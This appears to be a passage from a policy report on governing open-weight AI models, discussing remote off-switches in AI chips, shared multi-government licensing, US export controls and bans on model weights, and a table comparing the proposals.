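A remote off-switch in AI chips could undermine local control. Nvidia designs most of these chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. If the US or Taiwanese government could shut these chips down remotely, a ministry with K3.1 Pro on its disks would be no safer than one that used Fable 5 in June 2026. It might be worse off, because a shutdown would stop every model it had, including its own. Gomes cites a warning that even allies might refuse chips with a remote off-switch, and another that governments would probably come to use such controls for purposes besides safety.

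He proposes dividing the power. Several governments would have to sign an order before it took effect, just as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to arm them. Auditors could check a permanent record of each order, and the rules would expire unless governments renewed them. Regional bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur would do the checking, so a Brazilian ministry would not have to report to Washington.

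This helps, but a lot depends on what happens when governments disagree. Suppose seven governments share control and any decision needs five votes. If a chip works until five governments vote to stop it, three friendly governments can protect a country. If the chip needs a new licence every six months and five governments must approve it, three hostile governments can shut the country out by doing nothing. Gomes wants shared approval before anyone revokes a licence, but he also proposes licences that expire, partly so that offline military systems can take part. A country considering such chips should find out which rule applies before it buys them.

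Governments that want sovereignty would therefore have good reason to prefer chips without these controls. Safety advocates might like the controls more, because they offer some way to govern models that are already public. But the controls would still provide less oversight than central monitoring, because attestation can show that a chip ran a large model, but not that somebody used the model to write a ransom demand.

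### American bans and export controls on weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration announced US export controls on advanced chips and on the weights of certain closed models, but excluded any model whose weights were public. A company might have needed a licence to send its weights to a data centre abroad, but could have avoided the requirement by publishing them. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before this exemption could have much effect.

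The debate returned in the summer of 2026, this time over Chinese models. Tech Policy Press reports that officials suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for alleged distillation. The White House also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Mozilla reported that Washington decided against a ban that summer, but narrower measures remained under discussion. In early September, Lawfare described a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models and quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions were "on the table". In November, Meyers (2026) still asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

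#### Whether a ban could work

A ban would affect American and Chinese models differently. Washington could forbid American developers to publish new weights, and they would probably obey. But an article in Just Security warns that foreign users would then turn to Chinese models. American agencies would have less influence over what those users run. A licence that allowed publication only to approved foreigners would not help much either. Developers would have to check every customer, which would end open access, and misuse inside the United States would continue, as another Just Security article points out.

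Restricting model weights also raises a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether American law protects weights as speech, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case it does. A developer could at least delay a ban by challenging it in court.

The US government has less power over Chinese weights. It could order Hugging Face to remove Kimi K3.1 Pro and forbid American cloud companies to host it, which would stop many ordinary users because the model is hard to run at home. But it could not reach copies on foreign servers or private disks. Gomes compares weights with strong encryption, which the United States tried and failed to keep from spreading abroad in the 1990s. The comparison works for small models, but the largest ones also need scarce chips, so governments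 have more control over their use than they had over encryption software.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only if they are applied at the right points. Chips and large cloud companies are better targets than the model files. Tech Policy Press warns that broad limits could backfire by driving developers to other countries and making it harder to see where models go.

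Some critics draw a similar lesson from the June order against Anthropic. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the government struggled to keep the restriction in place while similar abilities were available elsewhere. Anthropic had also improved its safeguards by the time the order ended, so that difficulty only partly explains why it ended. Still, a government that struggles to restrict a hosted model for three weeks will find it much harder to restrict one that anybody can copy.

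A partial ban could still harm other countries. A ministry that runs K3.1 Pro on rented American machines would have to move its copy elsewhere as soon as the cloud company had to comply. Supporters of local control would see this as another reason to own the machines.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who could stop use after release | Who could observe use | Evidence so far | Main objectors |
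|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Nobody | Whoever runs the model | Resisted long attacks in small models, but K3.1 Pro still solved 81% of hacking tasks | Researchers who need the missing knowledge |
| Removable parts | The developer, for the complete version only | The developer, for the complete version only | Worked in models of up to 5 billion weights, none of them products | Institutes that depend on the removed parts |
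| Mandatory testing | Nobody, though a regulator could block release | Whoever runs the model | Governments tested K3 but could not delay it | Sacks and some open-weight developers |
| Staged release | The host, in a sandbox only | The host, in a sandbox only | Works for medical data, but the first Llama leaked | Hobbyists and dissidents |
| Closed weights on site | The vendor or its government, if the licence needs renewal | The customer | Los Alamos, a domestic customer | Supporters of open weights, and foreign buyers who fear a lock |
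| Host-country monitoring | Cloud companies and the local government | The same | Can reach rented machines, not private ones | Privacy advocates |
| Chip controls | Whoever controls the chip licences | Inspectors, in summary form | Mostly prototypes | Governments that fear a foreign off-switch |
| Bans and export controls | Governments, over hosts but not private copies | Nobody new | Failed for encryption in the 1990s | Open-weight developers and their users |
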